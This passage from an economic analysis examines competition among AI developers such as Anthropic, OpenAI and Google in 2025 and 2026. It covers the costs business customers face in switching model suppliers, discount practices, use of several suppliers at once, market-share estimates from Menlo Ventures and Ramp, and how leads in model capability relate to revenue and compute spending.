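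Users may also resist advertising. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* found that people preferred a version with advertisements as a compromise between a free service and a subscription, but used it less when the advertisements felt intrusive. Google can avoid this trade-off for longer than OpenAI. Gemini earns almost nothing directly, but if it keeps people from taking their questions to ChatGPT, it protects the advertising that Google already sells.

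The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a delayed launch costs among consumers. ChatGPT's daily users grew by 5% around the launch of GPT-5. With 390 million users at $9 each, that growth is worth about $175 million a year, so launching six weeks later would have cost some $20 million. Using the 26% growth that came with o1-preview, the cost would be a little over $100 million. Both estimates count only payments through phone apps and leave out subscribers who might have cancelled while they waited, but they also assume that the launch caused all the growth that followed it. Even several times the larger estimate would be a small part of OpenAI's revenue for a single quarter.

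## What it costs a company to change supplier

A consumer can paste a few notes into a new chatbot, but a company may have to rewrite software, repeat tests and negotiate a contract. Switching costs are the money, work and risk involved in changing supplier. High switching costs help a developer keep the customers it won while it was ahead, but they also make it harder to win customers from rivals.

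### Moving an AI agent

Imagine an insurer with an AI agent that reads claims, looks up policies and drafts replies. The agent runs on Claude, and the insurer wants to use one of OpenAI's models instead.

The company's engineers start with the prompts, the written instructions that tell the model how to do the job. They have probably added many lines to correct Claude's habits. A line that stopped Claude from writing too much could make another model write too little, so they have to go through the prompts again. Then they try the new model on old claims for which they know the right answer. Taboga points out that companies also tune their tests to a particular model, so the engineers may have to change some of the tests too.

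The agent also needs access to the insurer's policy database, email and payment system. Each connection has its own passwords and rules about what the agent may do. Other software decides which step comes next and what happens if a step fails. If the insurer wrote that software itself, it can keep most of it when it changes supplier, but if it used Anthropic's ready-made version, it has to build or buy a replacement.

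Before an insurer replaces Anthropic's model with another supplier's, its security staff check what the new supplier does with customers' data, and its lawyers negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. Taboga argues that for many banks, health-care providers, law firms and public bodies, these assurances matter more than capability. The insurer's employees then need time to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes. If the insurer promised to spend a certain amount with Anthropic this year in return for a discount, it may have to pay both suppliers until that commitment runs out.

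The total varies enormously. A programmer whose coding tool offers several models can change with a click, while a bank might need months.

Some of this work is necessary even when a company only moves to a newer model from the same supplier, which helps explain why old models stay in use. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests for open-weight models on AI Ping, a service run by their employer, in the last quarter of 2025. The original DeepSeek-V3 and R1 still had the most requests, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 and V3.2. The researchers suggest that a company may keep a model that has passed its tests even after better ones come out. They add that their data can't establish this, because they didn't follow individual customers over time.

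Anthropic's customers seem to upgrade quickly. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Many customers must therefore revise prompts and repeat tests about twice a year even if they stay with Anthropic, and trying a rival's model at the same time adds less work than starting from scratch. But the 80% presumably includes subscribers whose app simply offers them the new model, so it overstates how much testing customers do.

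### What makes moving cheaper

Many suppliers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI or Anthropic, so a company can sometimes change supplier by editing an address and a model name. But the formats don't always match. Li and colleagues tested these interfaces and describe failures including wrong error codes, empty error messages and settings that the supplier doesn't support. An agent that uses error codes to decide whether to retry a request could break, even if ordinary requests work.

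A company can connect its programs once to routing software such as OpenRouter, which then passes each request to whichever model the company chooses, or to a second one if the first is unavailable. Li and colleagues calculated that routing requests for one Qwen model to cheaper hosts would cost 37.8% less than buying directly from the official source. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing faster hosts would raise the average speed by about 90%. Both calculations compare hosts of the same model, and the researchers didn't check that every host's answers were equally good.

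Tools also have a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. It sets out how software makes tools and data available to a model. Once the insurer has connected its policy database through MCP, any model that supports the protocol can use the connection. Taboga still counts MCP among the switching costs, because the company has to set up passwords and access rules for the new supplier.

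Cloud marketplaces can save a customer much of the legal work of changing supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude alongside other developers' models, so a customer may be able to change models under a contract it has already signed. The customer can often count the new model's fees towards the same spending commitment. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through cloud providers. These customers may find it hard to leave their cloud provider, but that doesn't tie them to Anthropic.

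### Bidding early and charging later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s and later surveyed it with Joseph Farrell. In this theory, sellers cut prices to win customers who haven't yet chosen a supplier, sometimes selling at a loss, because they can charge those customers more once switching becomes expensive.

Whether a customer leaves depends on how long the rival's offer stays better:

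**Move if: yearly spending × rival's advantage × years the advantage lasts > cost of moving**

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on AI and a rival is 20% cheaper. The firm would save $200,000 in a full year, or about $33,000 in two months. The table shows what it should do if moving costs $150,000, and if a router and compatible interfaces have cut that to $15,000:

| Time the rival stays 20% cheaper | Saving | Moving costs $150,000 | Moving costs $15,000 |
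|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $33,000 | Stay | Move |
| 9 months | $150,000 | No difference | Move |
| 12 months | $200,000 | Move | Move |

The same calculation applies when a rival has a better model. After GPT-4, the median developer held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about eleven weeks. If the leader's model is worth an extra 20% of the bill to this firm, eleven weeks of it are worth about $42,000, which is less than the $150,000 cost of moving, so the firm stays. Short leads can therefore keep customers in place, since a firm that expects its supplier to catch up soon has little reason to leave. A developer that releases a model two months late would lose few customers like this one, but it could still lose those who can move for $15,000 and new customers who don't yet have a supplier.

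Switching costs also give the current supplier some power over price. If the rival's offer lasts a year, the firm would pay $800,000 for the rival's model and $150,000 to move. Its current supplier can keep it by cutting the bill to just under $950,000, a discount of about 5%, compared with the rival's 20%. The rival might offer to pay for the move if it expected to earn the money back in later years.

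A general price cut costs a seller with many settled customers more than it costs one trying to catch up, because most of those customers would have stayed at the old price. Anthropic's and OpenAI's behavior in 2026 was broadly consistent with this.

### The dispute over discounts

Large customers of Anthropic and OpenAI promise to spend millions of dollars a year in return for lower prices. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, managers at three software firms said Anthropic took about 15% off list prices but ended the discount as soon as a customer used up the tokens in its contract. The customer then had to negotiate a new agreement or pay list price, which is about 18% more per token (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). One manager said that "the second you hit the cap, you get phone calls and emails" from Anthropic's salespeople.

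OpenAI gave its customers until the end of the following month to negotiate. It also halved the price of new models for customers who bought them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. CodeRabbit, a code-review company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, went from buying most of its AI from Anthropic to buying most of it from OpenAI within six months.

A firm that uses $1 million worth of tokens a year at list prices loses $150,000 a year if its whole discount disappears. The move in the example costs the same amount, so switching to a supplier that still gave the discount would pay for itself in a year. A firm that uses $20 million worth loses $3 million a year and would recover $150,000 in less than three weeks, though a firm of that size probably has more to move.

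Parekh also points out that Anthropic was short of computing power. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to sell extra tokens at a discount, whether or not its customers can leave, so Anthropic's hard line on discounts doesn't establish that it had locked its customers in.

*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the advisory firm Forrester, expects the "charge later" part to follow Anthropic's share sale. It argues that suppliers still partly subsidize AI use and that investors will demand higher prices. This argument fits flat-rate subscriptions better than sales by the token. In April, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate plans. But according to Parekh, Anthropic told at least one business partner that its gross margin on existing models was around 75%, which a subsidized product wouldn't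 earn. Also, not all of Anthropic's list prices have risen. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8 in July. However, Parekh notes that Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work, have become more expensive as the company has changed their pricing.

### Companies that moved

The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. If it saved $3 million a year, even a move that cost $1 million would have paid for itself in four months.

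Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, had a different reason to move away from Anthropic, which had entered the same market with a product called Claude for Legal. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic*, a company analysis for investors by the research firm Sacra, which cites *Forbes*. A developer that sells its own applications gives some of its customers a reason to leave even if its models are ahead.

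Some of the largest buyers can also develop their own models. In July, Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to cut costs (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*).

Lindy, Spellbook, CodeRabbit and Microsoft all make software, so they have engineers who can carry out a change of supplier. Reporters are also more likely to write about a company that switches than about one that considers switching and decides against it. These cases show that companies can move large amounts of work to another supplier, but they are weak evidence of how many do.

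A customer can also save money by switching to a cheaper model from the same supplier. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early investor in Anthropic who said that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that by August some were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. One alternative is Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which costs 40% as much per token as Fable 5.1. A customer who switches to it has to run new tests but doesn't need a new contract.

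### Using several suppliers at once

Many companies use several suppliers' models at the same time, which is called multi-homing. They can then move part of their work, such as a tenth or half, to another supplier without closing an account.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily OpenRouter usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 to examine what happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all three cases, use of the new model jumped and settled within a few weeks, which is fast enough for a developer to win business during a two-month lead.

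Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a pattern that Demirer and colleagues also found. Neither Gemini release visibly reduced the use of the competing models he examined, so both releases seem mostly to have brought in additional use. He warns that other events at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have affected the results. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available for most of the period was also free, with limits on how much each developer could use.

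Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. In the programming apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But he had only totals for each app, which could come from people who all use several models or from people who each use only one.

Fradkin's most puzzling result is that many customers stayed with Claude on a marketplace where leaving was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, that its brand may have helped, or that coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last explanation resembles a switching cost. If customers stayed because they preferred Claude, they might leave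 as soon as they preferred something else. Taboga concludes from closed models' later loss of share on OpenRouter that users' loyalty isn't permanent.

Large companies also use several suppliers at once. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and found that 81% were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year before. All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and they didn't choose the companies at random.

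They also say that switching costs are rising, which favors suppliers that got into companies early. They don't measure those costs, but cite as evidence that many OpenAI customers still use older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough". Those customers may be keeping the old models because replacing them is expensive, or because they have no use for anything better. More companies now use several suppliers, which suggests that one part of the switching cost is falling. A company that already uses three suppliers has presumably been through the security and legal checks for each, so moving work between them costs less than bringing in a fourth.

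A company can use a developer's model without using that developer's software to run its agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a survey that VentureBeat, a technology news site, carried out in August. It asked which platform companies mainly used to coordinate their agents:

| Agent platform | Companies using it | Companies making it their main platform |
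|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75 | 52 (69%) |
| Anthropic | 45 | 17 (38%) |

A company that has built its agents on one platform has more to rebuild if it leaves. By the survey's figures, OpenAI's platform customers are more firmly attached than Anthropic's. But the companies surveyed volunteered, and most were mid-sized and outside the technology industry, so they may not resemble Anthropic's largest customers. The most popular platform also changed from Microsoft's in spring to Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Companies can't have rebuilt their agents that often. Marshall notes that the sample changed each time, which probably explains most of these changes.

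The companies are wary of depending on a model developer for coordination. A third expected to combine a developer's platform with outside software by the end of 2026, and 26% expected to rely on a developer-managed service. When asked for their main concern about this dependence, 28% chose a lack of flexibility across models and tools and 16% chose lock-in.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

According to Sacra's summary of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic had $13.8 billion in signed customer contracts at the end of September that it had not yet counted as revenue. That is about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate of almost $17 billion a quarter.

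At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion in contracted sales, equal to 2.8 months of sales at the second-quarter rate. The contracted amount had grown 28%, while revenue had grown 47%. Some of the contracts may run for several years, which would mean they cover even less of the next few months' sales. Customers who pay for what they use brought in 79% of revenue from January to September, and they can spend far more than they have committed to. Contracts alone would not secure most of Anthropic's revenue for long, though customers without one may still find it costly to leave.

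The filing's net revenue retention was much more impressive, at about 900%. This measure normally takes the customers a company had a year ago and compares what they pay now with what they paid then:

**Net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid last year**

A retention figure of 900% means that last year's customers now pay nine times as much in total, but some of them may have left. Suppose ten customers paid $100,000 each last year, five of them left, and the other five now pay $1.8 million each. Total payments rise from $1 million to $9 million, so retention is 900%.

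Growth in the whole market also raises the retention figure. Anthropic's revenue from January to September was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Companies were finding new uses for AI, and one that increased its spending on Claude ninefold may have increased its spending on OpenAI's models even more. Anthropic's retention figure for that customer would be high even though its share of the customer's AI budget had fallen.

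Like Claude's consumers, these customers had a good reason to stay, because Anthropic's models were often among the best available. A better test of lock-in would measure what share of their AI spending stayed with Anthropic after a rival's model overtook Claude.

Fast growth in a firm's spending can even make leaving more worthwhile. The firm in the earlier example wouldn't move for a two-month advantage when it spent $1 million a year. If its spending grew to $9 million, the same 20% advantage would save it $300,000 over two months, twice the original cost of moving. The firm would then stay only if its switching costs had grown too. That is likely if it has built more agents, but less likely if it mainly uses its existing ones more.

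Anthropic's largest customers have the strongest reason to make this calculation. Its five largest paid it roughly $8.3 billion from January to September, about a quarter of its revenue. That averages about $185 million a month each, and a customer paying that much would save about $37 million a month by moving to a supplier that was 20% cheaper. None of the five accounted for more than 10% of revenue, whereas two customers accounted for 12% each in 2025, according to McEachran. Parekh names Meta and the coding tool Cursor among Anthropic's biggest customers. Meta develops its own models, and Cursor has built one from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and now has the same owner as xAI, so both already have an alternative to Claude.

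## How market share among business customers has moved

Cases of individual companies changing supplier don't show how fast the whole market moves. The longest record is Menlo Ventures' series of estimates of how businesses divide their spending on model APIs:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
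| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 but was in second place 19 months later. It has regained a little since then. Between late 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic gained 15 percentage points and OpenAI gained 4, while Google lost 12 and smaller suppliers lost 7. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the 2024 figures, and Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) provides those for mid-2025.

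For its report *2025*, Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies and asked what share of their AI work ran on each model (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). It gave more weight to companies that used more AI, and checked the results against published revenue where it could. Because the survey asked about work rather than spending, it could understate an expensive supplier's share of spending unless Menlo corrects for price. For example, a company that splits its work equally between an expensive model and a cheap one pays the expensive supplier more.

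### Ramp's payment records

Ramp looks at receipts and bills from its customers, now more than 85,000 American businesses, and counts how many paid each developer in a given month:

| Share of businesses paying | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (old method) | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| April 2026 (old method) | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 (new method) | 41% | 39.5% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
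| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April. A month later, Ramp revised its method to capture more large-company spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that Anthropic rose 2.5 points in May and OpenAI fell 0.1. Under the new method, then, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May.

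From October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's share of business customers rose 20 points while OpenAI's fell only 3.5, so Anthropic didn't need to take customers from OpenAI to grow. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that paid either company paid both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Unless OpenAI was replacing lost customers almost as fast as they left, many of those that switched must have come from other suppliers or kept an OpenAI account as well.

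Anthropic's share of business customers rose 1.1 percentage points in July and 0.34 in August, while OpenAI's rose 0.23 and 0.09. News reports in August nevertheless said that OpenAI was recovering, and *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that it was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. That claim was probably about spending rather than the number of customers, but *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) notes that Ramp wouldn't disclose the amounts. OpenAI did gain more customers in September, when its share rose 1.1 points and Anthropic's rose 0.2. In October, Anthropic's share rose another 1.1 points and OpenAI's didn't change.

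SpaceX's AI division made the largest gain in October, rising from 4.1% of businesses to 6.3%. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects a three-way race that will force prices down.

### Why the measures disagree

Estimates for August to October 2026 put the same three companies in very different positions:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, September (Menlo) | 31% | 55% | 9% |
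| Token spending, week to September 25 (Ramp) | 44.2% | 51.3% | 1.6% |
| Token spending, week to October 23 (Ramp) | 35.1% | 60.5% | 1.9% |
| Main platform for AI agents, August (VentureBeat) | 33% | 11% | 24% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each measure counts. Ramp's count of businesses gives a firm with one $20 subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions. SpaceX's AI division had 6.3% of businesses in October but about 2% of token spending. A company can also coordinate its agents on OpenAI's platform while paying Anthropic for many of the tokens they use.

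The samples also differ. Ramp's customers lean towards technology, and large companies often use other expense software. Marshall adds that large companies often buy models on negotiated contracts or through cloud marketplaces, which may be why Google's share is so small in Ramp's data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows how much the choice of businesses can matter. In Ramp's sample, 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September, while in a representative US Census Bureau survey in the spring, only 19.8% had used AI in the previous two weeks. Benaich, who works for the investment firm Air Street Capital, points out that the questions differ too, since a payment doesn't mean that anyone used the product, and some companies use free tools.

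Even Ramp's own figures can show opposite trends. In Kharazian's monthly figures, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew faster in October than spending on Anthropic's. In Ramp's weekly figures, OpenAI's share of spending fell by nine percentage points in four weeks. The weekly figures come from businesses that use one Ramp product, and Ramp warns that they don't represent all the AI spending it sees. OpenAI's share of tokens fell by only three percentage points, so lower prices probably explain much of its lost share of spending.

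Two of the best-known surveys come from investors, and each ranks a company the investor has backed first. Menlo, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of API spending, while Wang and colleagues at a16z, an OpenAI investor, estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. But the a16z survey was earlier and covered only 100 very large companies, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

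The companies' accounts are a better check on who is ahead now. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. If 80% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion that quarter came from businesses, as PitchBook estimated for its revenue overall, businesses paid it about $9.3 billion. OpenAI took in only about $6.7 billion from businesses and consumers together. Anthropic was therefore almost certainly ahead among businesses by then, although this doesn't confirm Menlo's exact percentages or its ranking for 2025.

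### Falling share and rising sales

A company can lose share and still grow quickly. Menlo estimates that business spending on using AI, including applications as well as APIs, rose from $33 billion in 2025 to $177 billion in September 2026, an increase of 5.4 times. Suppose a seller had 20% of a market worth 100, and its share halved while the market grew at that rate:

| | Market | Share | Sales |
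|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After | 540 | 10% | 54 |

The seller now sells 2.7 times as much as before. It would have sold 108 if it had kept its share, but it still has more money for its next model.

Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%, but if API spending grew 5.4 times, Google's API sales still rose about 2.3 times. They may have risen more, because spending on applications grew more slowly than the rest of the market. Without applications, Menlo's totals rose sevenfold, from $14 billion in 2025 to about $99 billion in 2026. If API spending grew at that rate, Google's API sales tripled.

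The 5.4 figure is probably somewhat too high. 岳 (2026) explains in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that the 2026 figure is an annualized rate based on a survey from September 8 to 26, while Tully and colleagues presented the 2025 figure as spending for the year. In a market growing this fast, an annualized September rate is well above the year's total.

Growth may also slow. Kharazian found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. At that rate the market would grow by 22% in a year, and a seller whose share halved would lose 39% of its sales. Losing share to a rival would then hurt much more than it did in 2026.

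### Coding

The largest shift in spending has been in programming. Menlo put business spending on AI coding tools at $550 million in 2024, $4 billion in 2025 and $34 billion in 2026.

Anthropic had a large lead in coding before it had one in the wider market. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports Menlo's estimate that Anthropic had 42% of the coding market in mid-2025, against 21% for OpenAI. By the end of that year, Anthropic had 54% and OpenAI still had 21%.

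GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, was the first major AI coding tool. According to Tully and colleagues, Cursor took significant market share from Copilot by adding features faster and by offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as Anthropic released it, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners. Access to a better model helped Cursor compete with Copilot even though Copilot had far better distribution.

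Developers then began taking more of the market for themselves. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that combined sales of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, giving them 70% of the market. Other companies' coding tools lost much of their share, but their sales grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion.

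Menlo Ventures argues that AI agents do well at coding because they can act on the code directly and check the results. Being able to check results also makes it easier for a buyer to tell which model is better. A programmer can run tests to see whether the code works, while the quality of a marketing plan may stay unclear for months.

Rojas and Kharazian disagree about how easily these customers can switch. Rojas says switching costs rise fast once a team has built its tests and review process around one model. Kharazian wrote in May that Codex did the same tasks as Claude Code more cheaply and that switching costs between them were very low. Neither gives figures for how many teams switched between the two tools.

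Market share has changed even faster among open-weight models, whose customers are less tied to one developer. In late 2025, Meta's Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model in American companies, and Chinese models had only about 10% of open-weight use. By September 2026, Chinese models had 89% of open-weight spending, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi, and Llama had 7%. But open-weight models account for only 4% of businesses' spending on models, so this had little effect on the overall market.

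### Whether share followed the best model

Menlo dates Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when some companies switched from GPT-4. Anthropic's share doubled between Menlo's 2023 and 2024 surveys, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 Opus in between, and annual surveys can't separate the two models' effects. When asked why they changed models, 46% of companies mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance, which suggests that greater capability was only one of several reasons to switch. "Security and safety" probably includes the protection of company data, so the answer doesn't establish that customers reward developers for restraint.

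In Ramp's monthly data, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 3.6 percentage points in March 2025, the month after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That was still the company's largest monthly gain as of October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

Anthropic's growth sped up most clearly after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its share had been rising by about one point a month since March, and over the next six months it rose by more than three points a month. On OpenRouter, use by AI agents tripled in the week after the release. But Anthropic had already gained 2.1 points in October, and it released Opus 4.6 in February. Its share kept rising in April, when Ramp reported frequent outages and growing complaints that Claude had got worse.

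Even if Opus 4.5 caused all the extra growth, about 2.3 points a month, a short delay would have had a limited effect. Releasing it six weeks later would have left Anthropic about 3.5 points lower in April, at 31% of businesses instead of 34%. This assumes that customers would have waited, but some might have chosen OpenAI instead.

Claude Fable 5 is the best evidence that a more capable model doesn't always win much business. It ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic over the following month, and 11.4% of their spending. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Kharazian blamed Fable 5's low share on its price and a rule that Anthropic had to keep customers' data for 30 days. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* adds that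 some businesses had set cheaper models as the default for all their staff.

Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol that month, which implies that these businesses still spent roughly 1.5 times as much on all of Anthropic's models as on all of OpenAI's. Most of them paid for Anthropic's older or cheaper models.

GPT-5.6 coincided with a recovery at OpenAI. Willison, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by August OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% that quarter, after a slow start to the year. Anthropic's had grown 38% between May and July, so OpenAI's recovery didn't depend on Anthropic shrinking. In the week of September 7, OpenRouter users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenAI had also cut its prices by then, and the effect of a better model can't be separated from the effect of lower prices in these figures.

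Over a longer period, market share has not followed the general capability rankings. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands nine times from February 2024 to June 2026, but only once in Menlo's series and once in Ramp's count of businesses. Anthropic didn't lead the index between September 2024 and June 2026, yet most of its rise in market share came during those 21 months. Google led the index for three weeks in November and December 2025, and Google's market share then fell by more than half.

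Market share followed coding ability more closely than it followed rank on the general index. OpenAI led that index for about three-quarters of the 19 months in which it lost half its market share. Tully and colleagues say that Anthropic led the coding rankings for 18 months from June 2024, and that Gemini 3 Pro beat rival models on most major tests but not on the main coding test. Anthropic's lead depends on the benchmark, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the coding test that Fradkin used in 2025. Even so, Anthropic stayed at or near the front in coding, the work that businesses spent most on, for much longer than any developer stayed at the top of the general index.

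## Whether a lead today helps win the next one

A lead that brings only a few weeks' extra sales and some loyal customers leaves developers roughly level when the next model is due. A lead is worth much more if the money, customer data, staff or automated research it brings helps the developer build the next one.

OpenAI's long lead gave it a chance to benefit from extra money, data and staff, but whatever it gained wasn't enough to keep it in front. GPT-4 was the best model for almost a year, and OpenAI received half of businesses' spending on model APIs at the end of 2023. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Parekh, but Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly sales in 2026.

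### Leaders that pull away and followers that catch up

Economists have studied races in which the same firms compete repeatedly. In some models the leader gets further and further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance. In others the follower works harder and closes the gap. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, examined which outcome to expect when two firms choose how much effort to make and chance also plays a part. They found that the race tends to move towards whichever position gives the two firms larger combined profits, after subtracting the cost of their efforts.

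Some invented profits show why. In both rows below, the leader earns 70 and the follower 10 while one is ahead, but the rows differ in what each firm earns once they are level:

| | Each firm's profit when level | Leader's loss if caught | Follower's gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce price competition | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Mild price competition | 45 | 25 | 35 |

When competition is fierce, the leader has more to lose than the follower has to gain, so it invests more than the follower and the gap tends to grow. The follower tends to catch up when competition is mild, because it then has more at stake than the leader.

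In frontier AI, the price of an older capability falls towards cost once several companies can supply it, so a leader has a strong reason to stay ahead. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both earned a premium for their newest models at the same time, so a company that is behind also has good reason to catch up.

The cost of effort can also favor a decisive lead, because both firms can spend less if the follower falls so far behind that it gives up. However, Budd and colleagues also found that firms' efforts and the state of the race can reinforce each other, so the follower may work harder even when everything else favors the leader. The theory therefore allows a lead to grow or shrink.

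OpenAI has at times behaved as if falling behind made it try harder. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that it repeatedly released an update shortly after another company's model took first place in a popular ranking, for example after Google's did in August 2024. But OpenAI may have had some of those updates ready and waited until it needed them.

### Revenue and investment

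A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps build a better model. Anthropic's accounts suggest this loop has become stronger. In early 2025 the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents.

Most of the money still comes from investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash and its financing $110.8 billion. A lead therefore helps mainly by persuading investors that sales will keep growing. When Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion, it pointed to run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion and said it would use some of the money to expand its computing power. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut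 after record IPO* (2026).

But investors also fund companies that are behind. SpaceX, whose AI division has a small share of the market, raised $75 billion in June, although some of that will presumably go to rockets and satellites. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a quarter when its losses exceeded its revenue.

Some of a leader's spending helps a rival. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, and Google can use the profit to develop Gemini.

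### Money as a barrier and as a burden

In its amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic reported roughly $147 billion of liquidity, meaning money it could use at short notice. It also reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Eight days later it raised that total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timing, from which the yearly averages follow:

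| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year from customers. From late 2027, it will owe much more than that each year for computing, so it needs to keep growing.

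Few start-ups could raise such sums, but getting close to the frontier takes much less money. Benedict Evans saw no barrier to entry apart from capital and gave DeepSeek as an example. Nolan reports that DeepSeek had spent around $1.6 billion. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was among the top three models in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market.

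Reaching the top group is easier than leading it. Even with SpaceX's enormous data center, xAI had not led the Epoch Capabilities Index by June 2026, and businesses still spent little on its models in October.

These commitments are also a fixed cost for a leading developer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

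Suppose a developer has sales of 100, pays 60 for computing and 25 for everything else, and so makes a profit of 15. It then loses a fifth of its sales to a rival. If its computing bill shrinks in proportion, to 48, it still makes a profit of 7. If it has to pay the full 60, it makes a loss of 5.

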